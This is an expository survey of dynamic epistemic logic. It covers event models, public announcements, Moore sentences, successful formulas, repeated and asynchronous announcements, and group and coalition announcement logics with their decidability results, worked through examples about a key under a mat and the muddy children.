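Deleting worlds works only if everyone observes the whole event. If Anne whispers to Bob while a neighbour looks on, the neighbour may be unsure what Anne said, or whether she said anything. In work first presented at a conference in 1998, Baltag, Moss and Solecki proposed modelling uncertainty about an event in the same way as uncertainty about a situation.

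An *event model* contains a set of possible events and, for each agent, a relation between the events she cannot tell apart. Every event also has a *precondition*, a sentence that must be true for the event to happen. The *product update* combines a state s with an action a, which is an event model together with its actual event. It produces the new state s ⊗ a as follows:

1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) of an old world w and an event e whose precondition is true at w.
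2. At (w, e), an agent considers (v, f) possible exactly when she considered v possible at w and considers f possible when e happens.
3. The basic facts at (w, e) are those at w.
4. The actual world of the new state pairs the old actual world with the actual event.

Anne's e-mail about the key can serve as a test. Suppose that she writes to Bob if she has left the key under the mat and not otherwise, and that both of them know this. The event model has three events:

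```
mail read          -- Anne --  mail unread        -- Bob --  no mail
precondition: m                precondition: m               precondition: not m
```

The state before the mail has two worlds, w and v. Three pairs meet the preconditions: w with "mail read", w with "mail unread", and v with "no mail". Anne cannot tell the first two pairs apart, because only Bob sees whether he has read the mail. Bob cannot tell the last two apart, because he could not distinguish w from v and has seen no mail in either case. From a description of the event, the rule has constructed the same model that was used earlier to show that Anne does not know what Bob knows.

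Other kinds of event involve a third person. Before leaving for her holiday, Anne stands outside the flat with Bob and a neighbour, Carol. The key is under the mat, but neither Bob nor Carol knows whether it is. The table compares three ways Bob might find out.

| What happens | Possible events and their preconditions | What Carol considers possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne says aloud that the key is there | the statement (m) | the statement | m is common knowledge among all three |
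| Anne whispers it to Bob, and Carol suspects nothing | the whisper (m); nothing (always true) | nothing happened | Anne and Bob have common knowledge of m; Carol wrongly thinks that Bob does not know |
| Bob lifts the mat and looks, and Carol sees him do it but cannot see what is there | he sees a key (m); he sees no key (not m) | either event | Bob knows m; Carol knows that he knows whether m is true, but does not know herself |

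A public announcement is an event model with a single event, whose precondition is the announced sentence φ. The product update keeps only the worlds where φ is true, each paired with that event, so it gives the same result as Plaza's restriction.

The whisper produces three worlds, which are w with the whisper, w without it and v without it. The first is the actual world, and there Bob considers only that world possible. Carol is sure that nothing happened, so she considers only the other two possible. Those two form a copy of the old situation, in which Bob is as ignorant as she is. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld had already studied announcements to a group whose outsiders notice nothing, using *hypersets*, which are sets that may contain themselves. Moss proves in *From Hypersets to Kripke Models in Logics of Announcements* that their version agrees with the one based on worlds and arrows. He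 also works through a case in which someone takes A and B aside and tells them that p is true. It becomes common knowledge between A and B that p, and what C knew beforehand does not change.

Carol's arrows no longer lead back to the actual world, so she has belief rather than knowledge. If Bob now says aloud, "I know where the key is," his statement removes the other two worlds, because it is true only in the actual one. Those two were the only worlds Carol considered possible, so she now considers none possible and believes every sentence. A person in her position would presumably conclude instead that she had missed something. Baltag and colleagues found the same anomaly in a version of the muddy children in which A and B confide in each other while C is asleep. Van Eijck reports that this defect was one reason why logicians later combined event models with theories of how people revise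 their beliefs.

This problem does not arise when everybody looks on openly. In van Eijck's example, a coin lies under a cup and Alice peeks at it while Bob and Carol watch. They learn that she knows which way up it is without learning the answer. For this, the event of seeing heads needs the precondition "heads", and the event of seeing tails needs "tails". Van Eijck gives his second event a precondition that is always true. This describes a slightly different case, in which the onlookers cannot rule out that Alice has learned nothing, so his conclusion that they know she knows does not follow.

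Writing down the right event model can be hard even for specialists. In another version of the muddy children, C only pretends to be asleep and thinks she hears A and B whispering, while they believe that she has noticed nothing. The event model for this version has four events, and the updated model has 24 worlds. For a case where the suspicion is mutual and open, Baltag and colleagues admit that their model was the last of several attempts. At first they overlooked that what C suspects A and B of saying depends on which children are dirty.

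The reduction axiom for knowledge extends to all these events. If the precondition of event e is true, agent i knows ψ after e exactly when, for each event f that she considers possible when e happens, she already knows that ψ would be true after f. When Bob lifts the mat, for example, Carol will know that he knows whether the key is there, because she already knows that he would find out in either case. The events in these models change only what agents know. Baltag and colleagues mention that events could also change basic facts, which is necessary for a plan in which Bob picks up the key.

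### What "public" assumes

The term "public announcement" covers less than the everyday phrase does in some respects and more in others. A single event that deletes worlds makes four assumptions:

- The announced sentence is true. Whether the speaker is sincere is irrelevant, and a sincere mistake falls outside the definition.
- Everyone accepts it. Bob does not wonder whether Anne has misremembered, and nobody holds on to a contrary opinion.
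- Everyone receives it in the same step, and it is common knowledge that they do. A listener who might have been distracted calls for an event model with more than one event.
- Nobody in the model makes the announcement. The information simply becomes available to all the agents at once.

van Ditmarsch (2020), in *To Be Announced*, calls "truthful public announcement" a misnomer for these reasons. A person can be truthful and wrong, while the logic requires truth. "Announcement" suggests speech and a speaker, but the event may equally be a light going on that everyone sees. He has no quarrel with "public", because the agents receive the information synchronously. Plaza did not use the word "announcement" at all, and other authors have spoken of "revelations" and "public events". Van Ditmarsch's own preference is "public observation", which does not imply that anyone is speaking.

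Who makes an announcement can affect what people learn from it. In Plaza's treatment, a statement of φ by agent i removes every world where K_i φ is false, since an honest speaker says only what she knows. Suppose Anne has e-mailed Bob that the key is under the mat (m) and cannot tell whether he has read the message. An anonymous announcement of m removes the world in which the key is not there, but Anne still cannot tell whether Bob has read her message. If Bob says it, only the world in which he has read the message remains, so Anne learns that he has. A planner that represents Bob's remark as an anonymous announcement of m would leave out what Anne learns about Bob.

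Plaza lists further conditions under which his method gives the right answers. Agents never forget what they have heard, and they are logically omniscient. They also start from the same model, so each knows what kind of information the others have, as the muddy children know who can see whom. This last condition is demanding for strangers who must cooperate, because what each can observe must be common knowledge before anyone speaks. Even if all these conditions hold, the announced sentence may be false after the announcement, as the children's "I do not know" shows.

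## From 1998: true announcements whose content does not become known

Bob phones from the door again, and this time Anne says, "The key is under the mat and you do not know it," or m ∧ ¬K_Bob m. Her sentence is true at w, where the key is there and Bob cannot exclude v, and false at v, where there is no key. The announcement removes v, so Bob now knows m. The second half of Anne's sentence is therefore false at w, the only world left, and so is the whole sentence.

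Logicians call this a *Moore sentence*, after G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p". According to Yamada (2026), in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements*, Wittgenstein made the puzzle a central problem about belief and assertion, and Hintikka analysed it in epistemic logic. Bob can never know Anne's sentence. If he did, he would know m, and he would also know that he does not know m. What an agent knows is true, so he would both know m and not know it. As van Ditmarsch points out, Anne can know the sentence without paradox, because the ignorance it mentions is Bob's.

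Anne's announcement still makes the plan work. The key is under the mat in every world that remains, so m is common knowledge afterwards. But a planner that recorded "everyone now knows what Anne said" would store a falsehood, so it has to compute the state that the announcement produces and check the goal there. The formula [φ]ψ expresses this check, because φ is evaluated before the announcement and ψ after it, even when they are the same sentence.

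### Sentences that survive their own announcement

A formula φ is *successful* if [φ]φ is true in every state, meaning that φ is still true after any truthful announcement of it. It is *self-refuting* if [φ]¬φ is true in every state. Moore sentences are self-refuting, and *Bimodal logics with contingency and accident* (2018) derives from the reduction axioms that their negations are successful. The negation of Anne's sentence is "if the key is under the mat, Bob knows it", and anyone who truthfully announces this can truthfully repeat it.

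In a 2006 paper, Hans van Ditmarsch and Barteld Kooi showed that a formula φ is successful exactly when announcing it always makes it common knowledge, that is, when [φ]C φ is true in every state. If φ is always common knowledge afterwards, it is always true afterwards, because whatever is common knowledge is true. Conversely, suppose φ is successful and someone announces it. The remaining worlds are those where φ was true before, and since φ is successful, it is still true at each of them. Chains of links now lead only to these worlds, so φ is common knowledge.

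This argument needs φ to stay true in every state where someone could announce it. Suppose that all three muddy children are dirty. After the father's statement they all say "I do not know", which leaves the worlds DDD, DDC, DCD and CDD. At DDD, nobody knows yet whether they are dirty, so what the children said is still true, but none of them knows that it is. Child 3 cannot exclude DDC, where children 1 and 2 would now know that they are dirty, and the other two children face the same uncertainty. *True Lies* (2016) therefore distinguishes a successful update, where the sentence stays true after being announced in one particular state, from a successful formula, which stays true in every state where it could be announced.

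Many useful sentences are successful, including every formula built from basic facts and their negations with "and", "or" and K. These formulas cannot express ignorance, and removing worlds does not change the facts or take away anyone's knowledge of them. A true formula of this kind therefore stays true after every true announcement, including its own. *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012) credits the observation to van Benthem. Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, proves the converse, that any formula preserved by every announcement is equivalent to one of this kind.

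Some admissions of ignorance are successful too. If Bob says, "I do not know whether the key is there," his statement is true in either all or none of the worlds in any group he cannot tell apart. The announcement therefore keeps or removes whole groups, so Bob still does not know afterward, although a later announcement of m would end his ignorance.

A conjunction of successful formulas can be unsuccessful. Each child's "I do not know whether I am dirty" is successful by itself, but the conjunction of all three is not. In the seven-world model, announcing the conjunction removes DCC, because child 1 would know there that she is dirty. DCC was the only world that kept child 2 in doubt at DDC, so at DDC she now knows that she is dirty, and the conjunction has become false.

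Two successful formulas joined by "or" can also make an unsuccessful one. *Characterizing Successful Formulas* describes a stronger property that prevents this. A formula is *super-successful* if, wherever it is true, it stays true when some or all of the worlds where it is false are removed. Announcing "φ or ψ" removes only worlds where both are false, so if φ and ψ are super-successful, whichever of them was true stays true.

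### Why announcements fail

Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard explained in 2010 why some formulas about a single agent become false when they are announced. Any formula about one agent's knowledge is equivalent to a list of alternatives, each combining three kinds of claim: basic facts, what the agent knows about the facts, and what she considers possible. Announcing the formula doesn't change the facts or take away her knowledge of them. It can make only the third kind of claim false, by removing the last world where the possibility holds. "You consider it possible that there is no key" is such a claim, and announcing Anne's sentence makes it false because the sentence also says that there is a key. Holliday and Icard traced every unsuccessful formula about a single agent to a conflict like this.

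They also proved that three properties of a formula coincide for one agent: she can never know it, announcing it always gives her new information, and announcing it repeatedly eventually makes it false. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, adds that all three amount to "Moorean phenomena" and that new mechanisms appear with several agents.

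The e-mail about the key is an example with two agents. At w1 Bob has read Anne's mail, so both know m, but m is not common knowledge because Anne cannot tell whether he has read it. The sentence "The key is under the mat, and that is not common knowledge", or m ∧ ¬C m, is true at both worlds Anne considers possible, so she knows it, and Bob knows it too. Unlike the original Moore sentence, it can be known by everyone it concerns. But as soon as one of them says it aloud, m becomes common knowledge and the sentence becomes false.

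According to *True Lies*, nobody had yet characterised the successful formulas for several agents by 2016. A planner can still test whether a particular formula φ is successful by checking whether [φ]φ is valid, which is decidable for formulas built from K and announcements. For a single plan, it only needs to compute one updated model.

### Proving that something will be common knowledge

Anne often wants to establish beforehand that announcing φ will make ψ common knowledge, which is written [φ]C ψ. The ordinary operators cannot in general express this without an announcement operator, but van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi introduced a relativized operator, C(φ, ψ), that can.

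Its chains, as Benzmüller and Reiche (2022), in *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge*, define them, have at least one step, and φ must be true at every world they enter but need not be true where they start. If φ is a tautology, C(φ, ψ) is ordinary common knowledge of ψ. The reduction axiom, once more, is

- [φ]C ψ ↔ (φ → C(φ, [φ]ψ))

In the earlier model with worlds u1, u2 and u3, the chain from u1 through u2 no longer counts because p is false at u2.

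The operator [φ] inside the brackets is necessary. C(φ, φ) is true in every state, because a chain that enters only φ-worlds always ends in one. If the axiom had ψ in place of [φ]ψ, it would therefore imply that every announcement makes its own content common knowledge, and Moore sentences are counterexamples to this.

The operator can itself come after an announcement, and the rule for that case is

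- [φ]C(ψ, χ) ↔ (φ → C(φ ∧ [φ]ψ, [φ]χ))

In the new model, a step may lead only to a world that survived the announcement and where ψ is now true. The formula φ ∧ [φ]ψ expresses both conditions in terms of the old model. This rule lets us eliminate announcements one by one without needing another operator.

Proof systems that keep the ordinary C use a rule of inference instead. Choose a formula χ and show that these two formulas are true in every state:

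1. χ → [φ]ψ
2. (χ ∧ φ) → E χ

Therefore χ → [φ]C ψ is true in every state. To see why, suppose that χ and φ are true at w, and take any chain from w through worlds that remain after the announcement. By the second formula, everyone knows χ at w, so χ is true at the next world in the chain. That world remains after the announcement, so φ is true there too. Repeating this step shows that χ and φ are true at every world in the chain. By the first formula, ψ is then true at the last world after the announcement.

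For Anne's Moore sentence, χ can be any tautology. Her sentence implies m, and announcing it does not move the key, so m is still true afterwards. The second formula is true because everyone knows a tautology. By the rule, then, truthfully announcing a Moore sentence about m makes m common knowledge in any model.

With a less trivial χ, Anne can convey something she does not mention. Suppose it is common knowledge that if the key is under the mat, the alarm is off. Let q be "the alarm is off" and let χ be C(m → q). Then χ implies that q holds after a true announcement of m. Since χ is common knowledge, everyone knows it, as the second formula requires. So when Anne says the key is under the mat, it also becomes common knowledge that the alarm is off.

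Computers can do such proofs. Benzmüller and Reiche translated the logic into classical higher-order logic, for which general theorem provers exist, and the provers automatically solved the wise men puzzle, a relative of the muddy children, for up to four agents. Their first definition of validity required only that a formula be true at every world of the full model. A search program then found a formula that was true at both worlds of a two-world model but false at the world that remained after an announcement. They therefore changed the definition so that a valid formula must be true for every set of worlds that might be left.

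### The order of announcements

The order of two announcements makes no difference when both concern only basic facts, but it can matter when one of them is about knowledge. Suppose Anne wants to say "The key is under the mat" (m) and "Bob knows that the key is under the mat" (K_Bob m).

```
m, then K_Bob m:    w, v  =>  w  =>  w
K_Bob m, then m:    w, v  =>  no world left
```

In the first order, both sentences are true when she says them. In the second, her first sentence is false at both worlds, so nobody can truthfully announce it. Yamada uses the same pair of formulas to show that announcements do not generally commute, and also shows that the order of φ and ψ does not matter if and only if ⟨φ⟩ψ and ⟨ψ⟩φ are equivalent, where ⟨φ⟩ψ means that φ is true and ψ holds after someone announces φ.

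Two announcements that commute do not always have the same effect as announcing both sentences at once. Let φ be "the key is under the mat and Bob does not know it", and let ψ be "the key is under the mat, Bob does not know it, and the neighbour is out". Announcing either sentence makes the other false, so they cannot be truthfully announced one after the other in either order, and they commute for that reason. Yet Anne can truthfully announce "φ and ψ" as a single sentence. Both orders match the joint announcement only if announcing either sentence, where it is true, leaves the truth value of the other unchanged. A planner therefore needs to check this condition before merging two messages into one.

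Yamada also proves that if a sentence can be announced before or after every basic fact with the same result in every model, then the sentence is equivalent to one that does not mention knowledge. No announcement can undo an earlier one that removed worlds, so if Anne says too much, no later public statement will restore Bob's ignorance.

### Saying the same thing again

Announcing a formula a second time changes nothing in any model if and only if the formula is successful. After a successful formula is announced, it is true at every remaining world, so announcing it again removes none. If a formula is unsuccessful, there is some state where announcing it again removes worlds, as when the children repeat "I do not know".

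A hat riddle that Gerhard Woeginger wrote for a 2013 Advent calendar shows how much information repetition can convey. Santa gives 126 gnomes coloured hats. Each gnome can see every hat but their own, and Santa tells them only that he has chosen the colours so that each of them can work out their own. Whenever a bell rings, those who know their colour leave the room. van Ditmarsch (2025) shows that Santa's remark means that at least two gnomes wear each colour. If a gnome thought her colour might be unique, she could never work it out, because it could be any colour she does not see.

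Van Ditmarsch also works out a smaller case with two white hats, two black, eight rose, ten pink and ten yellow. The gnomes in white and black leave at the first ring, since each sees only one other hat of their own colour. Nobody leaves at rings two to six. The rose gnomes leave at the seventh ring, nobody leaves at the eighth, and the pink and yellow gnomes leave at the ninth.

From the second ring to the sixth, everyone observes that nobody has left, but this rules out different worlds each time. A gnome with a rose hat sees seven other rose hats. If hers were another colour, there would be only seven, and each wearer would see six and leave at the sixth ring. When they stay, she knows her hat is rose.

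The result also depends on what the agents observe in each round. Suppose that the muddy children start with only three possibilities, CCC, DCC and DDC. Child 3 knows in all of them that he is clean, so the announcement "at least one of you knows" is true everywhere, and repeating it never removes a world. If each child who knows steps forward instead, children 2 and 3 do so at CCC, only child 3 at DCC, and children 1 and 3 at DDC. A different group steps forward in each world, so everyone knows the answer after one round. The two kinds of announcement lead to the same result in the usual version of the puzzle, and van Ditmarsch admits that the difference surprised him after years of teaching the puzzle.

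Yamada (2026) examines what happens when someone repeats a sentence for as long as possible. Each repetition that has any effect removes at least one world, so a model with n worlds stops changing after at most n repetitions. With a single agent whose links form an equivalence relation, any model, however large, stops changing after at most 2ᵏ repetitions of a sentence with k basic facts. With two agents, there is no such limit. Yamada constructs a sentence with one basic fact such that, for every number n, some model stops changing after exactly n repetitions. The result extends to infinite models and infinite numbers of repetitions. But if every model stops changing after finitely many repetitions of a sentence, then one finite number of repetitions is enough for all models.

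The process stops when the sentence is true at every remaining world, and is therefore common knowledge, or when no worlds are left. So repetition eventually removes every world of every model if and only if the sentence can never be common knowledge. One such sentence is "The key is under the mat and you do not know it", which Anne cannot truthfully say twice. The children can repeat "None of us knows whether she is dirty" for ever if the father has not spoken, so that sentence can be common knowledge.

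The other 2026 paper uses the rule that deletes arrows instead of worlds, so one can still evaluate a sentence after an announcement has made it false. Yamada calls a formula *eventually successful* if, whenever it is true at first, it is true again after some number of repetitions of the announcement. It is *strongly eventually successful* if, from some repetition on, it stays true. These properties are equivalent for a single agent but not for two or more, and Yamada gives a formula that alternates between true and false forever in one infinite model.

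Yamada also shows that repetition always ends in common belief of the sentence, although this may take infinitely many steps. Common belief is a weak result under this rule, because agents with no arrows left believe everything. If Anne repeats her Moore sentence, the second announcement deletes Bob's last arrow, so he counts as believing what she said and every contradiction too. A planner that used common belief as its test of a successful message would count this one as successful.

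Deleting arrows also allows a false announcement to become true as a result of being made. Suppose there is no key, Bob is unsure whether there is one, and someone announces, "Either the key is under the mat or Bob believes that it is." Bob knows that he does not believe it, so he concludes that the key is there. He now believes it, which makes the sentence true. *True Lies* named such formulas after this effect.

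All these results are about one fixed sentence. Van Ditmarsch notes that if the language contains an operator for "after any number of repetitions", no algorithm can decide in general which formulas are satisfiable.

### Announcements that arrive at different times

In all these cases, everyone takes in each announcement in the same step, whereas people in a group chat read messages at different times. In 2017 Philippe Balbiani, Hans van Ditmarsch and Saúl Fernández González proposed a logic of *asynchronous announcements*, in which everyone is sent the same true messages in the same order but each agent receives them in her own time. The logic has separate operators for sending a message and for receiving one. An agent's beliefs depend on her initial uncertainty and on the messages she has received so far.

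A sentence can then become false before everyone has read it. Suppose Anne writes to a group, "The key is under the mat and Bob does not know it." Carol reads this first and phones Bob to tell him. When he opens the message, its second half is already false. He can still infer that the message was true when Anne sent it, so the key was under the mat then. Messages about ignorance are riskier. If Carol had written "I do not know where the key is" just before Anne's message arrived, Bob might read it an hour later and wrongly believe that she still does not know.

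Receiving a message also no longer makes its content common knowledge, even if the formula is successful. Bob cannot tell whether Carol has read the message yet, just as Anne could not tell whether he had read her e-mail.

Repetition stops being informative for a similar reason. The gnome with a rose hat can draw her conclusion at the seventh ring because everyone hears each ring together, and she knows that the others have had their chance to leave. If some of them might not yet have heard the sixth ring, she could learn nothing about her hat from their still being in the room.

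## From 2007: which goals can be reached by announcing something

All the results so far describe what follows when someone announces a given sentence. An agent with a goal instead knows what she wants to be true afterwards and has to find an announcement that makes it true. If Anne wants Bob to know that the key is under the mat, she can tell him so. This direct method does not always work, because stating what one wants someone to know can make it false, as Moore sentences do when announced. The question is then whether any announcement would achieve the goal.

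Johan van Benthem suggested in 2004 that "knowable" could mean "known after some announcement". In *‘Knowable’ as ‘known after an announcement’* (2008), Balbiani, Baltag and colleagues built *arbitrary public announcement logic* on this idea by adding one operator, ⟨!⟩, to the logic of public announcements. The formula ⟨!⟩φ is true at a world if ⟨ψ⟩φ is true there for some sentence ψ, which means that ψ is true and φ holds after ψ is announced. Its counterpart [!]φ means that φ holds after every true announcement.

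The sentence ψ must not contain the new operator. Otherwise the definition would be circular, because checking whether ⟨!⟩φ is true would mean trying every possible announcement, including ⟨!⟩φ itself.

In the two-world model of the key, ⟨!⟩K_Bob m is true at w, where someone can announce m, and false at v, where there is no key. The formula ⟨!⟩(K_Bob m ∨ K_Bob ¬m), which means that some announcement would tell Bob whether the key is there, is true in every state of every model. But no single sentence would tell him this in every state. A sentence that can be truthfully announced in every state is always true, so Bob would learn nothing from it. The right announcement therefore depends on which world is the actual one, and a speaker who doesn't know that may not know what to announce.

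### Truths that no announcement can make known

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch asked whether every truth can become known. Suppose the key is under the mat (m) and Bob does not know it. Then the Moore sentence m ∧ ¬K_Bob m is true, and Bob can never know that sentence. So if there is any truth that Bob does not know, there is also one he cannot know.

Philosophers usually call this Fitch's paradox, although Fitch did not call it a paradox. Balbiani and colleagues treat it as a fact and ask which truths can become known. They call a formula φ *knowable* if φ → ⟨!⟩K_i φ is true in every state for every agent i. Every successful formula is knowable, because announcing it when it is true makes it known.

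Some unsuccessful formulas are knowable too. Take the sentence "The key is under the mat, and either you do not know that or you know whether the back door is locked." If someone announces this to Bob, who knows neither fact, he learns where the key is but not whether the door is locked, so the sentence becomes false. If someone instead announces that the key is under the mat and the back door is locked (or unlocked, if it is), the original sentence stays true and Bob knows that it is true.

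Neil Tennant had proposed avoiding the paradox differently, by claiming only that a truth is knowable if knowing it would involve no contradiction. If "knowable" means "known after an announcement", this test admits too many truths. For example, it might be common knowledge that the alarm is off exactly when the key is under the mat. Knowing the sentence "The key is under the mat and Bob does not know that the alarm is off" is not contradictory for Bob in general. In this model, however, he cannot learn that the key is under the mat without also learning that the alarm is off, so he can never know the whole sentence.

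Every formula is knowable in a weaker sense, because for every φ there is an announcement after which Bob knows *whether* φ is true. Van Ditmarsch explains that it is enough to announce the truth value of every basic fact that φ mentions. Each of those facts then has the same truth value in all the remaining worlds, so φ does too. After such an announcement, Bob knows that the Moore sentence is false.

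Fitch's argument also shows that one agent cannot always pass on to another what she knows. Anne can know the Moore sentence about Bob, but no announcement can make him know it.

### What a particular speaker can announce

The operator ⟨!⟩ does not specify who makes the announcement. *Coalitions and Announcements* (Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch, 2008) therefore introduced operators for particular speakers, and *Group announcement logic* (Ågotnes, Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Seban, 2010) developed a logic based on one of them. In this logic, the formula ⟨G⟩φ is true for a group G if each member i knows a sentence ψ_i, and φ holds after all the members announce their sentences simultaneously while the other agents only listen.

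Each member i announces K_i ψ_i rather than just ψ_i, as in Plaza's treatment of statements by a particular agent, because a truthful speaker says only what she knows. This limits what a speaker can achieve, even when she uses the same words as somebody else.

Suppose Anne has read the script of a new film and knows whether the hero dies. The only showing so far broke down just before the last scene. If Bob was there, he wants to hear the ending. If he wasn't, he wants to find out in the cinema. Anne does not know whether he went. The hero does die, and Bob was at the showing.

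```
x1: seen, hero dies (actual)  -- Anne --  x2: not seen, hero dies
        |                                         |
       Bob                                       Bob
        |                                         |
x3: seen, hero lives          -- Anne --  x4: not seen, hero lives
```

Let φ be the goal "Bob knows how the film ends if and only if he has seen it". Carol, who knows the ending and whether Bob has seen the film, can tell them both, "Either Bob has not seen the film, or the hero dies." This announcement removes only x3. At x1 Bob now knows that the hero dies, while at x2 he still cannot exclude x4, so he does not know the ending. φ is therefore true at every remaining world.

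Anne cannot achieve this by announcing the same sentence. Since she does not know whether Bob has seen the film, she can announce "Either Bob has not seen the film, or the hero dies" only if she knows that the hero dies. Her announcement therefore removes both x3 and x4, so Bob learns the ending even if he has not seen the film.

An agent's announcement can only keep or remove whole groups of worlds that she cannot tell apart. Anne has two such groups, {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}, so whatever she announces, she either gives away the ending or tells Bob nothing.

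### Knowing that something would work and knowing what to say

Suppose that Carol is not there and Anne has to decide alone.

| What Anne does | If Bob has seen the film (x1) | If Bob has not seen it (x2) |
|---|---|---|
| She says that the hero dies | φ is true | φ is false, because he knows the ending |
| She says nothing about the ending | φ is false, because he does not know the ending | φ is true |

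At x1 Anne can make φ true by speaking, and at x2 she can do so by keeping quiet. ⟨Anne⟩φ is therefore true at both worlds she considers possible, so K_Anne ⟨Anne⟩φ is true, which means she knows that one of her options would work.

The formula ⟨Anne⟩K_Anne φ is nevertheless false. It requires an announcement after which Anne knows φ, so φ would have to be true at both x1 and x2 afterwards. If she reveals the ending, φ fails at x2, and if she does not, it fails at x1.

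One might think that ⟨Anne⟩K_Anne φ is only about what Anne knows after speaking. The reduction axiom for knowledge shows that it is also about what she knows beforehand. Let ψ be the sentence she announces:

1. ⟨K_Anne ψ⟩K_Anne φ is equivalent to K_Anne ψ ∧ K_Anne [K_Anne ψ]φ.
2. If Anne knows ψ, she knows it at every world she considers possible, so her announcement removes none of these worlds.
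3. At each of these worlds, [K_Anne ψ]φ is therefore equivalent to ⟨K_Anne ψ⟩φ.
4. The formula in step 1 is thus equivalent to K_Anne ⟨K_Anne ψ⟩φ, which means that Anne knows in advance that announcing ψ would achieve φ.

The two formulas therefore differ in the order of "there is" and "she knows". ⟨Anne⟩K_Anne φ means that there is an announcement that Anne knows would work, which philosophers call knowledge *de re*. K_Anne ⟨Anne⟩φ means that she knows there is an announcement that would work, which they call knowledge *de dicto*. The *de re* formula always implies the *de dicto* one, because if one announcement works at every world Anne considers possible, then each of those worlds has an announcement that works.

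To act on a plan, Anne needs *de re* knowledge. What she says depends on her information, which is the same at x1 and x2, so she will say the same thing in both, and whatever she chooses fails in one of them. Robert Moore's agent has the same problem with a safe whose combination she does not know. A planner that accepted K_Anne ⟨Anne⟩φ as sufficient would produce the plan "Anne says whatever works", which she can carry out only by guessing.

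Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch also describe a still weaker sense of ability, in which the agent can achieve a goal but does not know that she can. If Anne's goal is that Bob has seen the film and knows how it ends, she can achieve it at x1 by telling him the ending, but at x2 nothing she says would achieve it. Since she cannot rule out x2, K_Anne ⟨Anne⟩φ is false when φ is this goal.

It is less clear what it means for several speakers to know what to say. Each might know which joint announcement would work, they might have common knowledge of it, or only one might know and tell the others. They might also be able to work it out only by pooling what they know. Even if they have common knowledge that several joint announcements would work, they still have to settle on one.

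### What happens when people take turns

In the film example, Anne can solve her problem by asking Bob whether he has seen the film. If he says yes, only x1 and x3 remain, and she tells him the ending. If he says no, she keeps it to herself. In both cases she knows that φ is true afterwards.

In group announcement logic, if a group can reach a goal by several announcements in turn, it can also reach it by a single simultaneous one. This holds because nobody learns anything new about the world from her own remarks, and whatever an agent adds later in response to others only removes worlds she could have removed from the start. At x1, Bob's "I have seen the film" and Anne's "The hero dies" lead to the same state whether they speak in turn or at once.

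But if they speak at the same time, Anne must choose her words before she hears Bob's, when she does not yet know whether to reveal the ending. The law therefore guarantees that a suitable combination exists, but not that the speakers know which one it is. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch make the same point about the Russian cards problem, a puzzle about exchanging secrets in front of an eavesdropper. They conclude that the truth of the group formula is necessary for a safe protocol but not sufficient.

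### When other people may speak too

In group announcement logic, everyone outside the group stays silent. *The expressivity of quantified group announcements*, by Alechina, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, contrasts this with *coalition announcement logic*, where agents outside the coalition may also make announcements. The formula ⟨[G]⟩φ, also from the 2008 paper, means that the members of G can make a joint announcement after which φ holds, whatever the others announce at the same time.

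Suppose Bob wants to remain ignorant of the film's ending, and let h be "the hero dies". Then ⟨Bob⟩¬K_Bob h is true, because Bob can stay silent and the definition of ⟨Bob⟩ has Anne say nothing. But ⟨[Bob]⟩¬K_Bob h is false, because Anne can speak too, and nothing Bob says can prevent her from giving the ending away.

The difference also affects whether two abilities can be combined. Anne can bring it about that Bob knows the ending while she does not know whether he has seen the film. Bob can bring it about that she knows whether he has seen it while he does not know the ending. Each can do this if the other is silent, but the two outcomes cannot both hold. In coalition announcement logic, separate coalitions can always combine what they can achieve, because a coalition can achieve a goal only if it can do so whatever the others say.

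Agents outside G may be able to prevent something by speaking at the same time as G that they could not prevent by replying afterwards. So ⟨[G]⟩φ is not equivalent to the claim that G can say something after which no reply by the other agents makes φ false. Researchers had conjectured that the two were equivalent, but van Ditmarsch gives a counterexample. G's announcement can remove the only worlds that made two remaining worlds different, for example because an agent knew some fact in one but not in the other. After that, no sentence can separate those two worlds, so a reply can no longer remove one and keep the other, though an announcement made at the same time as G's still can.

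### What the operators add and what computers can decide

For a single agent, ⟨!⟩ adds nothing that the language could not already express, and Balbiani and colleagues give equivalences that eliminate it. For two or more agents it does add something, which the film example can illustrate. Consider the formula

⟨!⟩(K_Bob h ∧ ¬K_Anne K_Bob h)

which means that some announcement would tell Bob that the hero dies without letting Anne know that it had. This is true at x1, where Carol's sentence has this effect. Now take a simpler model with only two worlds, "hero dies" and "hero lives", and a link for Bob between them. The only informative announcement that can be true at "hero dies" is one that removes the other world, and then Anne knows that Bob knows. The formula is therefore false there.

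Suppose some formula without ⟨!⟩ were equivalent to this one. It would mention only finitely many basic facts, so we can choose one it leaves out and use it as "Bob has seen the film". A formula without ⟨!⟩ that does not mention this fact has the same truth value at x1 and at "hero dies" in the simpler model. The formula with ⟨!⟩ has different truth values at these two states, even though it does not mention the fact either, because ⟨!⟩ covers announcements about every fact in the language.

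For a given finite model, a computer can still evaluate such formulas, and so decide whether a given situation allows a plan of announcements. It first merges worlds at which all the same sentences are true, since no announcement can remove one and keep the other. It can then try every set of remaining worlds that includes the actual one. With n worlds left there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, so this soon becomes slow. Evaluating these formulas is PSPACE-complete for all three logics, whereas checking a formula about one specified announcement takes only polynomial time.

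Deciding whether a formula is true in at least one state is much harder. Tim French and Hans van Ditmarsch proved in 2008 that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary public announcement logic, and later work extended the result to the other two logics. The proofs use the *tiling problem*, which asks whether copies of a finite set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite quarter of the plane so that touching edges match. No algorithm can solve this problem for every set of tiles. For each set, one can write a formula that is true in some state exactly when the tiles fit, so an algorithm for deciding the formulas would also solve the tiling problem.

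*Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ¹₁-hard* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2023) uses a version of this method with three agents. Five kinds of world represent the four sides and the centre of each tile. One agent cannot tell apart the worlds of a single tile, and the other two link each tile to its neighbours above and to the right. The operator [!] ensures that the tiles form a proper grid. For example, one condition requires that after any announcement, if one of the tiles directly above a given tile still has its centre, then all of them do. If a sentence could distinguish between two of these upper tiles, an announcement could remove the centre of only one, and the condition would fail. The upper tiles must therefore all be alike.

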